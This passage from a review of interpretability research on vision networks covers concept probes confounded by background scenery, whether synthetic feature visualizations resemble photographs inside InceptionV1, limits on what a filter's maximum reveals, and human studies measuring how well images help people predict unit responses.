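| Standard and outlines averaged, one weight per filter | 84.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

Using one weight per filter helped in nearly every case. Outlines helped most with new backgrounds but considerably reduced ordinary accuracy. More training images also improved the standard and outline probes, but did little for the difference of averages, because one horse on a beach barely changes an average that includes 99 on grass.

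No remedy came close to solving the problem. Even the best probe was right only 60.7% of the time with new backgrounds, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the artificial look of pasted images. The last column is also hard to judge without knowing how large the objects were, since evidence spread evenly over a picture would score the object's share of the picture's area. A drawback of outlines is that they favour features that fill the whole object. The outline probe for "car" responded to shiny metal, while the standard one responded more to wheels and road.

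But even a misaligned direction can contain a good deal of the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated TCAV scores for "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A small step in the "dog" direction raised the scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, while most other classes stayed near 50%.

In several late layers, the "dog" direction had no such effect on dog breeds, although concepts generally become easier to read with depth. This result weakens an argument for the hierarchy of knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that probes could read colours well from every layer, while their accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers. They took this as confirmation that later layers build high-level concepts from simpler features. But if probes for objects rely partly on scenery, their accuracy could also rise because roads and pastures become easier to recognise. Repeating the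 measurement at each layer with new backgrounds would help separate the two explanations.

### Do synthetic images resemble photographs inside the network?

Feature visualization needs no concept pictures, so it avoids the biases of a probing set. But it can produce images unlike any the network was trained on. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network processes these images the same way it processes photographs.

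They used the final layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. If a synthetic image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same filters on the way to the output as photographs of cats do. At each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the responses to two images, which measures whether the same responses tend to be strong in both. They then put the result on a common scale:

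```
similarity = (synthetic − different) / (same − different)
```

"Synthetic" is the average correlation between synthetic images and photographs of the same class, "same" is the average between photographs of one class, and "different" is the average between photographs of different classes. Suppose two cat photographs correlate at 0.50, a cat and an aeroplane at 0.30, and a synthetic cat and a real one at 0.32. The similarity is (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1, so the synthetic cat is barely closer to real cats than an aeroplane is.

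The measured similarity was roughly zero through the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images don't explain how the network processes natural ones.

The result is less informative for the earliest layers than for the middle ones. Two cat photographs may share hardly more edges and colours than a cat and an aeroplane do, which leaves little similarity for a synthetic image to reproduce. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but object parts should match, and the mismatch extends into the layers that supposedly detect those parts. Their check covers synthetic images made for classes, not for filters in the middle of the network, so it doesn't directly test the pictures of curve detectors.

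Someone with access to a network can also manipulate its visualizations without noticeably changing how it handles photographs, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on visualizations alone.

### What a maximum leaves open

Even a perfect visualization has a basic limitation. It shows the input that produces a filter's highest response, and a function's maximum doesn't determine its other values. Take two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1:

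```
f(x) = x¹⁰
g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰
```

Both f and g increase from a minimum of 0 at x = 0 to a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a visualization of their lowest and highest points would be identical. Yet at x = 0.5, f is about 0.001 and g is about 0.999. If f and g were filters and x measured how dog-like a picture is, f would respond only to near-perfect dogs, while g would respond to almost anything slightly dog-like.

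Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version. Anyone who knows a function's minimum and maximum can guess the midpoint everywhere and never be wrong by more than half the range. They show that no way of using the visualization can guarantee a smaller error, because for every function there is another with the same lowest and highest points for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range at some input. This holds even if the user knows that the function is a neural network or that it never decreases. In these cases, the visualization can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether the function's value at a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

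The guarantee holds only under strong assumptions. If the user knows that the function of x is a straight line, the values at the two ends determine every value between them, so the value at 0.5 must be 0.5. With more than one input number, even knowing that the function is linear isn't enough for an exact prediction.

A theorem about guarantees concerns the worst case, and trained filters may be much better behaved than the worst function with the same maximum. The argument also applies to the photographs that activate a filter most strongly. Experiments are needed to measure how much synthetic images or these photographs help in practice.

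### Can people predict a filter's response?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, defines the usefulness of an explanation as an improvement in prediction:

```
utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)
```

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, had already measured this for InceptionV1. Participants saw pictures that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly, and chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The pictures were either synthetic images or photographs from ImageNet. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without pictures, they were close to the chance level of 50%. The utility was roughly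 30 points for synthetic images and 40 for photographs.

Photographs also made people faster and more confident. In a second experiment with 23 participants, those familiar with convolutional networks did no better than the others. Filters that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, so the result doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of filters.

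Borowski and colleagues argue that the test should use photographs because people want to understand how networks handle natural images, though this could give photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images. A better objection to relying on photographs is that they can contain misleading correlations. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not reveal which of the two a filter detects. Supporters of feature visualization argue that synthetic images isolate the feature that causes the response.

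Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a filter and made two versions of it, covering a square of 90 by 90 pixels where this reduced the response most in one and least in the other. Participants had to decide which version activated the filter more. Someone who knows that a filter detects eyes should realise that covering the eyes reduces its response more than covering the ears.

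Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with no images, a gain of only 7 percentage points. Photographs worked equally well, alone or mixed with synthetic images. Participants would have been right 63% of the time if they had always chosen the version that covered less of the main object. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

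The square is wide enough to cover an eye together with much of the face, so this test can't show whether synthetic images help people distinguish the two. Some filters were also much easier than others. But if synthetic images gave people a clear idea of what causes a response, the improvement would probably have been more than 7 points.

### Larger networks and weaker responses

The filters of newer networks might be easier to understand than those of InceptionV1, because a larger network has more filters, so each one may have to represent fewer concepts. To test this, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units from nine networks, including ConvNeXt, vision transformers and networks trained on 400 million captioned images. More than 1,900 people gave over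 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

People given photographs as the explanation were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did slightly worse. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every network tested with both. The gap was smallest for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, but photographs still helped far more.

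In most of the networks, filters in early layers were about as easy to understand as those in late layers. The exceptions were the two networks trained on captioned images, where filters in later layers were easier to understand.

The 80% success rate came from a relatively easy test, which used the photographs that activated each unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a harder version for two of the networks, with less extreme test images drawn from around the 99th percentile of each unit's responses. Accuracy fell sharply when the explanations were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

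People who had seen the images that activate a unit most strongly knew surprisingly little about the images that activate it slightly less. This is a problem for any method that names filters by their strongest responses. The responses formed one smooth distribution without a separate peak at the top, which Zimmermann and colleagues take as a sign that both sets of images involve the same behaviour. Their argument isn't conclusive, because responses to several concepts can also blend into a smooth distribution, but the finding doesn't depend on it.

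Testing people is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that human tests of all the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) has since introduced an automatic measure that correlates well with the human results.

### Exploration, and images closer to nature

The developers of the standard method for making synthetic images warned in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Geirhos and colleagues quote this warning and repeat the developers' advice to combine the images with photographs. They also recommend using the images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

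This defence is reasonable for work like the study of the curve detectors, where a picture suggested what a filter might detect and other tests followed. It is weaker for claims that rest on the pictures alone, such as a filter's label that nobody has tested further. Adding photographs doesn't necessarily help, since the mixture in the covering experiment was no better than photographs alone. But participants had only a few seconds for each decision, while a researcher can follow up an odd detail in a synthetic image. None of these experiments measured how often such details lead to a discovery.

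Newer methods try to keep the images close to photographs. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, don't search for the single most activating image. Instead, they draw images from the distribution

```
q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))
```

Here p(x) is the probability of an image x among natural images, s(x) is how strongly it activates the feature, and β sets how much activation counts. Suppose 90% of natural images don't activate a feature at all and 10% activate it with strength 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the second group makes up 45% of the new distribution. An unnatural pattern with strength 5 but a probability of one in a billion would remain extremely rare, although a search for the maximum activation would return it. In practice, p comes from an image generator called a diffusion model, which the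 method steers towards higher activation at each step.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to a convolutional version of DINOv3, a recent vision model, and to features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder. For 100 randomly chosen features, four people and two AI models rated sets of images on a scale of 1 to 4 for how clearly the images shared a meaning. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for an earlier method that maximises activation and 1.95 for one that steers an image generator with text. The raters also described the new images slightly more consistently. All three methods reached similar levels of activation, so the new images weren't clearer just because they activated the features less.

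The ratings show that people find the images easier to describe, but not that the descriptions are right. A generator biased toward natural scenes tends to produce objects people can name, whether or not the feature depends on the whole object. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss unnatural-looking evidence that the network uses. The raters also didn't compare the new images with the photographs that activate each feature most. Those photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in the test where they chose between two photographs. Running that test with the new images would show whether they help people predict a feature's responses.
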